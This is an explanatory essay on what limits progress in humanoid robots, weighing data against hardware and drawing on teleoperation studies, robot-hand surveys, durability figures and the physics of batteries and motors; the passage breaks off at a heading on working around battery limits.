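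People who believe data is the bottleneck have a good reason to start data companies, so this pattern does not show that anyone is insincere. Still, investment may favour some diagnoses over others, because a company can put a price and a date on 100,000 hours of recordings but not on an idea nobody has had yet. Lichtenberg reports that venture capital for humanoid startups had more than doubled its 2025 record by the end of November 2026, so founders had a strong incentive to describe the remaining problem as one that money can solve.

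Remarks that do not help the speaker's business deserve more weight. Carolina Parada leads robotics at Google DeepMind, which introduced vision-language-action models. She told Quanta Magazine that even an internet-sized set of position data would very likely not be enough, since people also feel forces when they open a bottle. Wu sells demonstrations but thinks the field neglects the physics of its machines. Jim Fan of Nvidia, which sells simulators, has complained that unreliable hardware slows work on software. Hurst expects useful home robots to take ten years, and his remark appeared a month before Agility's stock market listing (Black, 2026, *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*). Agility sells to warehouses, though, so pessimism about homes hurts its business less than it would hurt a maker of household robots.

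A representative survey of roboticists would avoid much of this selection, but there doesn't seem to be one on this question. The nearest thing is a set of audience polls at ICRA debates in 2019 and 2020, which drew about 400 and 1,100 people. *The future of robotics research*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, reports that the organisers polled the audience before and after each debate. One motion was that the spread of deep learning is an obstacle to scientific insight, and another was that robotics relies too much on benchmarks and simulation. Neither was about what limits progress most. Majority opinion shifted notably during some debates, even when speakers were defending views they did not hold, which suggests that many roboticists held their opinions loosely.

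Interviews by journalists give a rough substitute. James Vincent, who toured humanoid factories for Harper's Magazine, asked many roboticists inside and outside the companies whether more data would be enough. He told Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025) that he found no clear answer. Most of the experts Quanta Magazine asked thought robots would need advances in both hardware and software, but none thought they would need a breakthrough in materials, such as artificial muscles.

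### Progress or fashion?

If roboticists change their diagnosis because they have removed an obstacle, robots should improve before the diagnosis changes. If they are following fashion, the diagnosis should change when another field has a success, whether or not robots have improved.

Walking and running fit the first pattern. After the falls of 2015, better motors became available, and researchers replaced hand-written balance equations with policies trained in simulation. Understanding AI (2026) reports that a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than the human world record. The fastest robot a year earlier had taken more than 20 seconds. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin saw a similar change at the robot football tournament RoboCup, where humanoids began to fall less often and no longer needed people to follow them around.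 Roboticists now complain more about hands, force and unfamiliar stairs.

Even here, no single diagnosis was right. Biswas told AIhub (2026) that a combination of better hardware, new algorithms and new ways of training was responsible. Kim says that reinforcement learning solved much of the walking problem but that hardware was "the enabler". The field's progress also didn't reach every company. Xu's startup lost months trying to make its robot walk, long after other companies' humanoids could run.

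The growing tendency to blame data looks more like fashion. Google's arm farm was already collecting grasps on a large scale in 2016, so roboticists knew they needed data before the 2020s. The shortage hasn't ended, either. Armen Aghajanyan, another founder on Bessemer's panel, estimates that 50,000 to 60,000 hours of teleoperation data are now openly available, yet Adcock and Yao still name data as the bottleneck. The change was that language models succeeded by training on enormous amounts of text, and many roboticists began to expect the same method to work for them. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks connects the hype about generative AI with the hype about humanoids. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol told AIhub that the exhibition floors at robotics conferences used to be all drones, then all robot dogs, and are now all hands and humanoids.

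Still, fashion only partly explains the turn to data. ALOHA made recordings much cheaper, independently of developments in language models. And in Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics", the model without earlier robot data never succeeded. That result is stronger evidence that robot data matters than any executive's opinion, but it cannot confirm Adcock's view that data is the only thing missing.

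Better hardware also made existing methods and data more useful. Reinforcement learning was available before Kim's motors, but robots could not withstand the practice it required. Jason Ma, co-founder of the robotics company Dyna, gives a similar example on Bessemer's panel. Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of first-person video, was of limited use to roboticists at first because no working humanoid had a body much like a person's. It became considerably more useful as humanoids improved. Researchers who test a training method or dataset on today's robots could therefore discard one that would work on better hardware.

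## Are today's robot arms, hands and touch sensors good enough?

A robot that fails at a task may have a bad policy, a bad body, or both. The teleoperation test helps to tell which, because if a person can do the task by piloting the robot, its body is good enough for that task.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a success, but even a success has limits. A pilot standing beside the robot can watch the task directly instead of through the robot's cameras, and one success does not show that the hand would survive a year of the same task.

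Steven Byrnes applies the test to future AI in a comment under Inference Magazine's article. He writes that people become fairly good at using an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after only hours of practice. He argues that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, should learn at least as fast. It could then pilot existing robots without a long programme of robotics research first. Byrnes says it "was not a true intelligence explosion" if the resulting AI could not do this.

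That last step makes the argument partly a matter of definition, because an AI system could outdo every human researcher and still be unable to pilot a robot arm in real time. The comparison with people also overlooks that a new human pilot has spent decades using their hands and only has to learn how the controls correspond to them. An AI would need to get that background from recordings, simulation or practice, so the argument is better evidence about whether hardware is a limit than about whether data is.

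### What people can do through a robot

Byrnes's claim about how fast people learn has held up well. In *TeleDex* (2026), seven people who had never used the system controlled a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, using a smartphone to track their hand and wrist. After two minutes of practice, all seven could do all three tasks. Moving objects back and forth took them 74 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for a person using bare hands. Pressing marked piano keys took 76 seconds compared with 21, and taking an object out of an egg carton took 19 compared with 7. The true gap is probably wider, because the bare-handed person worked at a pace suited to demonstrating the task.

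*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on ten everyday tasks, even with experienced operators. Each task was tried 40 times with each method. The paper's new method uses two small control arms that resist the operator's movement when software predicts a failure. For half of the tasks, the table gives the number of successes and the average time of successful trials.

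| Task | Bare hands | Virtual-reality controls | Controls with learned assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 s, 40 of 40 | 234 s, 31 of 40 | 157 s, 39 of 40 |
| Uncap a pen and put it down | 7 s, 40 of 40 | 52 s, 33 of 40 | 31 s, 40 of 40 |
| Pour water | 12 s, 40 of 40 | 104 s, 34 of 40 | 78 s, 40 of 40 |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s, 40 of 40 | 328 s, 28 of 40 | 174 s, 38 of 40 |
| Scoop soybeans | 12 s, 38 of 40 | 70 s, 27 of 40 | 44 s, 39 of 40 |

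Across all ten tasks, operators succeeded in 77% of trials with virtual reality and 98.5% with assistance, almost the same as with bare hands. The robot's body could therefore do nearly everything the operators failed to do with virtual reality. But even with assistance, the tasks took about four to nine times as long as by hand.

Some of the slowness goes away with practice. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compared moving an eye surgery instrument by hand and by remote control. By the fourth trial, remote control still took three times as long, but the gap was shrinking by about 27 seconds per trial. Though slower, the remotely controlled instrument took a path about a quarter shorter.

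Robots that work without a pilot are about as slow as those with one. Rivière and Denain put them at 3 to 10 times slower than people, perhaps partly because many of them learned from recordings of teleoperated robots. But they also report that Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods, works at close to human speed, and that Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload heavy boxes faster than people do. Neither has humanlike fingers. Arms already seem good enough for a lot of work, but it is less clear whether hands are.

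### Is the fault in the robot or the controls?

An experiment at MIT comes close to testing a robot hand's hardware separately from its controls. In *DEXOP*, Fang, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a robot hand without motors and connected it by metal linkages to a frame worn on a person's hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, and the wearer feels any resistance the robot's fingers meet. The version they tested had only three fingers and seven degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move). Four people did the same four tasks with this device, with a teleoperated motorised hand of matching shape, and with their bare hands.

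| Task | Teleoperated hand | Worn robot hand | Bare hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a tiny screw with a power drill | Never succeeded | 6 a minute | 11 a minute |
| Install a light bulb and lampshade | 86 s, 15 of 20 trials | 11 s | 4 s |
| Close a cardboard box | About 80 s, 3 of 20 trials | 5 a minute | 16 a minute |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 5 a minute | 12 a minute | 22 a minute |

People wearing the robot hand could use a drill, so its three fingers are enough for the task. Fang and colleagues think the remote pilots failed mainly because they couldn't tell whether the index finger was on the trigger. The wearers were still two to three times slower than people using their bare hands. That difference is a better estimate than the remote pilots' failure of how much the hand's shape and lack of skin sensation limit it.

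The experiment does not show that the whole robot is good enough, because human muscles powered the worn hand and a human arm carried it. But the motors probably don't explain such large differences. The motorised hand's fingertips can press with about 55 newtons, compared with 60 to 70 for the worn hand's. The motorised hand's slowest joints turn at 5 radians a second, fast enough to bend a finger fully in under half a second. The sample was small and the team was testing its own invention, but neither easily explains an eightfold difference in speed.

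Other work also suggests that the controls limit what robots can do. *DexDirect* (2026) compared two camera-based methods, TeleDex and AnyTeleop, with one in which the person guides the robot arm directly. In the same amount of time, ten people completed 481 successful demonstrations with direct guidance, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. When typing with a remote system, short key presses were hard to time because the robot responded late. In *DexterityGen* (2025), the operator showed roughly what to do and a learned controller handled the fine finger movements. The operator could then perform skills that had been impossible with the same hand before.

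Unlike these people, an AI pilot could read joint angles and motor currents directly instead of guessing them from video, and it would not need to translate the movements of a five-fingered hand into those of a three-fingered one. The results people get with today's controls therefore probably underestimate what the machines can do.

### Why are piloted robots so rare?

Companies rarely hire people to operate robots remotely in ordinary jobs, even though many capable people would take remote work at low wages. Sceptics infer that robot bodies are not good enough. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades and use little energy, and robots do not come close on any of these.

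The reply is that a piloted robot saves no labour, because it only moves the work elsewhere and slows it down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot costs $6 an hour to own and maintain, its pilot earns $3 an hour, and the work takes six times as long as it would by hand. A job that takes an hour by hand would then cost $54. Replacing the pilot with a free AI that worked no faster would only cut this to $36, because the robot would still need six hours. A free AI that worked as fast as a person does by hand would cut it to $6.

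So the rarity of piloted robots shows that the whole arrangement is uneconomic, but not which part makes it so. A good AI pilot could make the same machines profitable if most of the delay comes from the controls, as the MIT experiment suggests, but not if it comes from the machines themselves or if they wear out quickly. People do use teleoperation where they cannot go themselves, such as in hazardous places, and its slowness matters less there.

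### Human and robot hands compared

Robot hands have improved quickly. When Inference Magazine argued that they were too weak and insensitive, it used two older designs as examples: NASA's Robonaut 2, which has a payload of 9 kg, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has a payload of 4 kg and costs more than $100,000. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys more than 40 hands, including a human-sized one from Unitree that has 22 independently driven joints and costs about $6,500.

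The table compares recent robot hands with human hands. The robot figures come from Pei's survey, and most are manufacturers' own claims. The count of human degrees of freedom comes from *Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult* (2023) by Khamis, whose company makes touch sensors.

| | Human hand | Robot hands of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 27 | 20 to 22 in leading models, 6 in common cheap ones |
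| Strength | An average man lifts about 20 kg in each hand | One model has a 30 kg rating; fingertips of two others press with 15 and 20 newtons |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors, with some 1,000 at each fingertip | 1,140 and 1,500 sensing points in two densely covered models |
| Size | Muscles partly in the forearm | Several at about human size, weighing 600 to 750 g |
| Working life | Decades, with self-repair | Ratings of 300,000 to 500,000 grasps |

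The strength figures need care, because carrying and pinching are different. If two fingertips each press on an object with force N, friction can hold it up only if

2 × μ × N ≥ W

where W is the object's weight and μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. With μ at 0.5, fingertips that press with 20 newtons can hold about 2 kg. If the object is wet and μ falls to 0.2, they can hold only 0.8 kg. The same hand could carry much more by hooking its fingers under a handle, so a 30 kg rating doesn't mean that a hand can pull out a tight plug.

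Recent robot hands match human hands on single measures but not on all of them at once, as Newman also argues. One open-source hand in Pei's survey can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its fingertips press with only about 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. The trade-off comes from where the motors are. Small motors inside the fingers and palm give precise control of each joint, but they overheat and limit the force. Large motors in the forearm are stronger and keep the hand light, but they pull on tendons that stretch, rub and go slack.

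It is less clear how closely a robot's hand needs to resemble a human one. Xiaomi compared robot hands on 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom held objects stably 15% to 38% more often than simpler ones, with little gain beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, so it has an interest in that result. Pei also cites a review of 125 papers, which concluded that humanlike design does not help a robot move objects within its hand.

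The best evidence that simple hands can do a lot is Physical Intelligence's attempt at the "Robot Olympics", in which its two-fingered grippers used a key and spread peanut butter. Holson, who set the tasks, had expected some of them to require many-fingered hands. But his sequel, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, lists the tasks that nobody had completed. They include the orange and dress-shirt tasks, which Physical Intelligence's gripper could not manage, and taking a key in one hand and putting it in a lock without help from the other. Physical Intelligence's robot had needed both grippers to reorient the key, which a robot using one hand would have to do with its fingers.

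### Does dexterity need touch?

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies were training their robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had announced plans to teach manipulation mainly from video of people at work. Brooks thinks such video leaves out most of what makes hands skilful.

His argument begins with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which succeeded by learning from large datasets that engineers already knew how to record and prepare. Telephone companies had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, and written language already consisted of symbols. But nobody has developed a standard way to record, store, send or play back what a hand feels. Video doesn't measure how hard people press, so a company can collect a million hours of it and still lack that information.

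Brooks then argues that people depend on touch. He cites two videos from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Roland Johansson. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb from anaesthetic, and she fumbles with the matches, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

The friction formula helps to explain why, since the right grip depends on how slippery an object is, and nobody can tell that exactly by looking at a match or a wet glass. Some receptors in the fingertips detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before it falls. A robot without that signal has to squeeze harder than necessary, which can break an egg, or move slowly enough for its cameras to notice a slip.

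But the woman with numb fingers did light the match. Her muscles could still sense force, and she was using habits she had learned with working fingertips. A policy trained without touch might learn other habits, such as pushing an object against a surface to steady it. The demonstration is better evidence that touch makes people fast and reliable than that dexterity requires it.

Results from robots that rely on vision support the same conclusion. Holson works with Brooks, who had quoted Holson's list of the weaknesses of current training methods with full agreement. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence published its attempt at a set of tasks Holson had chosen. In a passage quoted by *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson says he chose tasks that he thought needed force sensing, and concedes that the company "solved all of them with pure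 vision and pincer grippers". Still, Rivière and Denain found that the robot was about five times slower than a person at using its key, and that it failed in nearly half of its trials across all the tasks. Nobody has yet shown that vision is enough to do these tasks at a person's speed, thousands of times in a row.

There is also direct evidence that touch helps. One system in Pei's survey succeeded 25% more often on average with touch-sensitive fingertips. But a robot may need far fewer sensors than a person has receptors. Another team cut the number of sensors on a Shadow hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. Robots can also get some touch information without touch sensors. The DexHand 021 estimates forces to within 0.2 newtons from the behaviour of its joints.

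In an earlier workshop note, Brooks called for simultaneous progress on mechanisms, skin materials, long-lasting sensors, control algorithms and learning methods. By late 2026, good touch sensors were on sale. Some are skins whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, some measure the movement of small magnets, and some use a camera inside a soft fingertip to film how it deforms. The manufacturer Sanctuary says its sensors can detect a force of 5 millinewtons, about the weight of half a gram. A shortage of sensitive devices therefore no longer explains why touch data is scarce, and in that respect Brooks's complaint is now mainly about data.

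Problems with touch data are hard to separate from problems with hardware. Most cameras produce similar images, so a video can train many different robots, but each type of touch sensor produces its own kind of signal. Pei considers this variety a major obstacle to reusing recordings on another hand. A company that collects 100,000 hours of touch data may lose much of the data's value when it changes sensor supplier. Better algorithms might translate between sensors, but they could not recover forces that the original sensor didn't measure. A worn sensor may also give different readings from a new one.

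### How long do robot hands last?

Pei concludes that robot hands are now mainly limited by their durability under realistic loads, not by their number of joints. Companies that install robots have seen some popular hands break after picking up a 5 kg object about 50 times. In a warehouse, one robot may make 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that rate, a hand that lasted 300,000 grasps would wear out in 30 to 38 days. This estimate is rough because makers seldom say what load they used or what they counted as a failure.

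The Wuji Hand costs about $16,000, and its maker claims that it lasts for more than 300,000 grasps. If it failed at 300,000, it would cost about 5 cents per grasp, or more than $400 a day in a busy warehouse, not counting the rest of the robot. A hand that cost the same but lasted a million grasps would cost between $130 and $160 a day.

Most published endurance tests are much shorter than a robot hand's working life. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) reports a two-hour test of 5,143 grasps, about half a day of warehouse work, with no growth in finger-position error. *ORCA* (2025) reports 2,250 grasps in two and a half hours, after which the team stopped the test because it thought this was enough. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports more than 400,000 cycles of opening and closing with no cable failure, but that test measured wear from movement, not from gripping heavy or sharp things.

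Skin is probably more fragile than cables, since it touches everything. Newman reports that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. The ORCA team left durability tests of its sensors for later. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is why factories still use suction cups and simple two-fingered grippers.

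Experience with humanoids supports this. According to Pei, Figure reported that the forearm, where humanoid makers increasingly put the hand's large motors, failed most often in its trial at a BMW factory. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September 2026 that Tesla had increased production of its Optimus humanoid about tenfold but was struggling to make it reliably, partly because of the hands. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the hands were breaking and the AI could not handle unfamiliar situations. A month later Elon Musk moved the target for customer deliveries to late 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the reasons. Musk has an incentive to be optimistic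 about Optimus, so the admission carries some weight.

Designers can also make hands cheap to repair instead of making them last. The ORCA hand's joints pop out of place before they break, and the owner of an Aero hand, whose parts cost about $314, can print a new finger. Such hands suit a laboratory better than a warehouse, where a stopped robot holds up other work, but that difference would shrink if robots could replace the parts themselves.

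Better control would help too, because a policy that grips no harder than necessary strains the fingers less. Better design would also help, and physical tests of new designs need not be very slow. At the Aero hand's pace of 1.2 cycles a second, a million cycles take less than ten days, and a laboratory can test many hands at once. AI researchers could use such tests to try several designs a year, if someone could build the prototypes fast enough. Damage from grease, grit, hot pans and falls is harder to reproduce on a test bench, and some of it will show up only after hands have spent months in kitchens and factories.

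## How far do batteries and motors limit mobile and humanoid robots?

Unlike a robot arm bolted to a bench, which can run from the mains, a humanoid has to carry its own battery, and its motors have to support the added weight. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to figures from the battery maker LG Energy Solution cited in *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026), while an industrial shift lasts eight to twelve hours. The Chinese robot maker UBTECH gave the same range when its new U1 humanoid drew criticism over its battery (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026).

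How long a robot runs depends on two quantities:

runtime = battery energy ÷ average power

A robot that draws 500 watts from a battery holding 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) therefore runs for four hours.

The table below gives published figures for five current humanoids. Figures for three of them come from the makers' documents: Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) and the product page of the Chinese company Unitree. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports Agility's figures for its newest robot. Tesla engineers described the Optimus battery in an interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *特斯拉Optimus上岗，为CyberCab无人车充电* (2026). The last column divides energy by runtime where both are available.

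| Robot | Mass of robot | Battery energy | Stated runtime | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | – | 2.3 kWh | 5 h | 460 W |
| Atlas | 90 kg | – | 4 h, or 2 h with heavy lifting | – |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | – | 1.5 h | – |
| Optimus | – | About 2.5 kWh | – | – |
| Unitree H2 Plus | 70 kg | 0.97 kWh | About 3 h | 324 W |

These runtimes are hard to compare because most makers don't say what the robot was doing. Figure claims five hours "at peak performance" without defining the phrase.

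### Standing, walking and lifting

The clearest breakdown of power use is for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. *Spot Specifications* lists a 564 Wh battery that lasts 180 minutes with the robot on but its motors off, about 90 minutes in typical use, and about 60 minutes when it also powers equipment on the robot's back. Those times imply average draws of 188, 376 and 564 watts. About half of Spot's typical consumption therefore goes to computers, sensors and other electronics rather than the motors.

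Standing uses energy too. People stand with nearly straight legs, so their bones carry most of the weight. A robot that stands with bent knees has to push constantly with its motors, and since nothing moves, all the electricity they use becomes heat.

Heavy work can double a robot's power consumption. An early version of Digit had a 1 kWh battery that lasted three hours in light use and half that in heavy use, according to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*. That works out to an average of 333 watts in light use and 667 watts in heavy use. Atlas's runtime also halves when it lifts heavy things. Carrying a steady load can take much less extra power. The Italian research institute ICAR-CNR says that Unitree's four-legged B2 walks for over five hours unloaded and over four with 20 kg on its back.

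Very little of the extra power goes into raising the load. Lifting a 20 kg box by one metre takes about 200 joules, so a robot that did this every ten seconds would need an average of only 20 watts to raise the load. Most of the early Digit's extra 333 watts probably became heat in its motors and gears. Better joints or a policy that chose better postures could save some of that power.

### Why doubling the battery doesn't double the runtime

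Consider an illustrative 70 kg robot that includes a 10 kg, 2 kWh battery and draws 500 watts. It runs for four hours. With a 20 kg battery it would have twice the energy but weigh 80 kg. If power rises in proportion to mass, it would draw 571 watts and run for seven hours, not eight. In general,

T = e × m ÷ (p × (M + m))

where T is the runtime, m is the battery's mass, M is the mass of the rest of the robot (60 kg), e is the energy per kilogram of battery (200 Wh) and p is the power needed per kilogram of robot (about 7.1 W). An eight-hour shift needs a battery of 24 kg. However large the battery, the runtime stays below e ÷ p, which is 28 hours.

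The result depends heavily on the battery and the robot's efficiency. Spot's 5.2 kg battery stores only 108 Wh/kg, counting the weight of its case and electronics.

| Version of the example robot | Battery needed for eight hours |
|---|---|
| Battery stores 108 Wh/kg, like Spot's | 67 kg |
| Battery stores 200 Wh/kg | 24 kg |
| Battery stores 300 Wh/kg | 14 kg |
| Battery stores 200 Wh/kg and the robot needs half the power | 10 kg |

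Halving the robot's power consumption would extend runtime more than increasing the battery's energy density by half. Power consumption is only roughly proportional to weight. Computers draw the same power however heavy the robot is, so extra battery capacity helps slightly more than a proportional estimate suggests. But a heavier battery may also need a stronger frame and bigger motors, which add more weight. Unitree's H1 weighs about 47 kg, while the H1-2, with longer arms and more joints, weighs about 70 kg and has the same 864 Wh battery. If power consumption were proportional to weight, the extra weight alone would cut runtime by a third.

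The battery also has to supply short bursts of power. When a robot stumbles or lifts something, many motors draw current at once, and the battery's internal resistance makes its voltage drop. Hawkins warns that a battery designed only to maximize stored energy may not hold its voltage during these bursts, which can disrupt the electronics. Cells that deliver high power usually store less energy, since more of their weight goes into conducting current.

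Connecting more of a battery's cells in series reduces heat in the cables but not the voltage drop within each cell. *Robot Joints, Lunar Nights, and the Fine Print* (Taylor, 2026) compares two ways to connect 56 cells for a peak of 3 kilowatts. With four parallel strings of 14 cells, the battery supplies about 50 volts and 60 amps. With two strings of 28, it supplies about 100 volts and 30 amps, which cuts the heat in the same cables to a quarter. Each cell still delivers 15 amps, so its voltage drops just as much.

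### Why motors are hard to shrink

A motor's torque (turning force) comes from current flowing through coils in a magnetic field. The same current heats the coils:

torque = k × I

heat = R × I²

Here I is the current, R is the resistance of the coils, and k depends on the magnets and windings. Doubling the torque produces four times the heat. A motor can exceed its long-term limit for a few seconds before its coils get too hot. This is one reason makers give separate figures for brief and sustained loads. Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly but only 30 kg continuously. Unitree rates the H2 Plus's arms at about 7 kg, with a peak of 15 kg. If the load alone set the current, the peak load would produce more than four times as much heat as the rated load.

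Small motors produce less torque for their mass than large ones of the same design. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its mass to an eighth. If each square millimetre of copper carries the same current, the motor's torque falls to a sixteenth, because the coils produce an eighth of the force and apply it at half the distance from the axis. Small motors cool more easily because they have more surface for their volume, so they can carry somewhat more current per square millimetre, but this recovers only part of the lost torque.

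Small motors can spin fast, so engineers add gears that trade speed for torque. Ignoring friction, a gear ratio of N makes the joint turn N times slower than the motor and multiplies its torque by N. It also multiplies the motor's apparent inertia at the joint, its resistance to changes in speed, by N squared, because the motor has to speed up N times as much as the joint and the gears multiply the torque this requires by N.

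Suppose a motor's spinning part has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m². Behind a 10:1 gearbox, it would feel like a 40-gram weight on the end of a half-metre arm. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, it would feel like a 4-kilogram weight. That arm would hit a person with the extra inertia and be hard to push away. Friction in the gears makes it even harder to push. This stiffness is also a problem when the robot inserts a plug or catches its balance, because small errors in position then produce large forces.

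Lower gear ratios make joints easier to push, but the motor has to produce more torque. To get the same joint torque through a 10:1 gearbox as through a 100:1 gearbox, the same motor would need ten times the current and would produce a hundred times the heat. Designers instead use wider motors, with magnets further from the axis, which is how Sangbae Kim's MIT robots could survive their falls. These motors make the joint heavier and bulkier.

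Software can make a stiff joint behave like a soft one by measuring the force on the joint and moving the joint out of the way. But the software needs time to react, so the joint's physical inertia determines how hard it hits in the first few milliseconds of a collision.

### Are motors worse than muscles?

The table compares muscle with a robot's geared electric joints. Apart from Unitree's claim for the H1, the figures are rough textbook values.

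| | Human muscle | Electric joint |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power per kilogram | 200 to 300 W | Several hundred watts |
| Peak torque per kilogram | About 100 N·m at the knee | 189 N·m claimed for Unitree's H1 |
| Efficiency while moving | 20% to 25% of the food energy used | Often 60% to 85% of the electricity used |
| Ability to yield | Stretches under load, and the person can stiffen or relax it | Good with low gearing, poor with high gearing |

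Inference Magazine lists low torque density among the weaknesses of electric actuators, along with slow reactions, high inertia and poor performance at small sizes. Unitree's self-reported peak figure suggests that large leg joints can briefly match muscle on torque, but heat makes sustained torque much lower. The criticism about torque density applies better to fingers and wrists, where motors have to be small.

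Muscle is also soft, quiet and able to repair itself, and many muscles can act on the same joint. Tendons store energy at each step and return it, while most robots must brake with their motors and recover only some of the energy.

Robots run out of energy sooner than people mainly because batteries store much less energy per kilogram than body fat, not because motors waste it. A person uses roughly 300 watts of food energy while walking, close to the H2 Plus's average draw. But a kilogram of body fat stores about 9 kWh. Even at 25% efficiency, it yields about 15 times as much mechanical work as a kilogram of good battery driving an efficient motor. A person can also refuel by eating.

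### Hydraulics, tendons and artificial muscles

Hydraulic robots pump oil into cylinders, pushing each piston with a force equal to the pressure times the piston's area. At 20 megapascals, a common industrial pressure, a piston of 5 cm² pushes with 10,000 newtons, enough to lift about a tonne. A closed valve can also hold a load without using power. Hydraulics therefore suited powerful early robots, including the first versions of Atlas. But pumps are heavy and noisy, oil leaks, and restricting the flow to control movement wastes much of the energy as heat. The humanoids in the first table all use electric motors.

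Tendon-driven robots keep electric motors but move them closer to the body and pull on the joints with cables. This makes the limbs lighter and safer. A motor 60 cm from the shoulder adds 36 times as much inertia to the arm as the same motor 10 cm away. But the cables stretch and wear, as they do in robot hands, and the robot still has to carry the motors.

ARIA, the British research agency, funds several attempts to replace the usual motor and gearbox. Inference Magazine describes five kinds of artificial muscle:

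- One stacks layers of material with liquid droplets and electrodes between them. Electricity makes the droplets compress, which could give very fine control of finger joints.
- Another uses a braided sleeve around a muscle driven by air or liquid. The braid redirects the outward push of the fluid, making the contraction more precise.
- A rubbery material contracts when a current passes through it. It needs very high voltages at present, which the project is trying to reduce.
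- A soft pouch produces movement by shifting fluid around inside it.
- The last project is developing synthetic muscle fibres.

Three more projects aim to reduce the number of gearboxes. One replaces the gears with magnets of different polarities, whose fields transmit the rotation. Another is shrinking an existing actuator that uses pairs of magnets to move in a straight line. The third is developing clutches that could send power from one gearbox to several joints.

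Artificial muscles could help most in small joints that need to be soft, where motors are weakest. They are less likely to solve the battery problem, because an air-driven muscle needs a pump and one that runs on thousands of volts needs electronics to produce them. They should therefore be judged by the efficiency and weight of the complete system after millions of contractions. None of the roboticists interviewed by Quanta Magazine expected to need an artificial-muscle breakthrough, so ARIA's projects are better evidence of where present actuators fall short than of what useful robots will require.

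### How much better can batteries get?

The lithium-ion cells that Sony began selling in 1991 stored about 80 Wh/kg. Good cells now store 250 to 300 Wh/kg, an improvement of 3% to 4% a year. At that rate, energy density doubles in about 20 years.

Robot batteries have improved faster than the cells inside them. Figure reports a 94% gain in energy density over three generations. Its first robot carried a bulky battery on its back, while the newest has one inside the torso, in a steel and aluminium case that also forms part of the robot's structure. But a battery cannot store more energy per kilogram than its cells do, so better packaging cannot keep producing gains like this.

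Chemistry sets a limit on the cells. A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes, and much of the weight is material that only holds the lithium in place. In graphite, the usual negative electrode, each lithium atom needs six carbon atoms. A gram of graphite can store 372 milliamp-hours of charge, and a gram of a typical nickel-based positive electrode about 200. Since both have to store the same charge, their combined capacity per gram is

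1 ÷ (1/372 + 1/200) ≈ 130 milliamp-hours

At 3.7 volts this gives about 480 Wh/kg. Pure lithium metal stores 3,860 milliamp-hours per gram, so using it in place of graphite would almost eliminate the weight of the negative electrode. But energy density would rise only to about 700 Wh/kg, because the positive electrode would weigh as much as before. The casing, electrolyte and metal foils make up perhaps 40% of a real cell's weight, which leaves about 290 Wh/kg with graphite and 420 with lithium metal.

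Solid-state cells replace the liquid between the electrodes with a solid, which is one way to make lithium metal practical and less likely to burn. Pasternack reports in *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* that they are starting to leave the laboratory, with two American companies pursuing rival ways of manufacturing them. Cost is a serious obstacle for robots. The Korean battery maker SK On says that solid-state robot batteries have to justify a fourfold increase in manufacturing cost (Amir, *The 8-Hour challenge*, 2026). The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 says in *人形机器人现“电量焦虑” 行业正在积极探索换电等不同路线* (2026) that solid-state cells are still some way from mass production and that semi-solid cells are the most feasible interim option.

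Other chemistries have much higher limits. Lithium and sulphur could in theory store about 2,500 Wh/kg, but real cells store a small fraction of that and tend to wear out after fewer charges.

Robots cannot simply use electric car batteries. *EV batteries cannot simply power humanoid robots* (Huang, 2026) identifies two obstacles: the technical upgrades that robots need and the difficulty of spreading costs over small, customised orders. Costs should become easier to spread as production grows. Figure designed its new battery for a production line that can make 12,000 robots a year, replaced machined parts with stamped and cast ones, and says the battery costs 78% less than its predecessor. In an interview reported by 凤凰网, the Tesla engineers said that the battery is not the main cost of Optimus, whereas in a car it accounts for a quarter to a third of the cost.

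### Working around the battery

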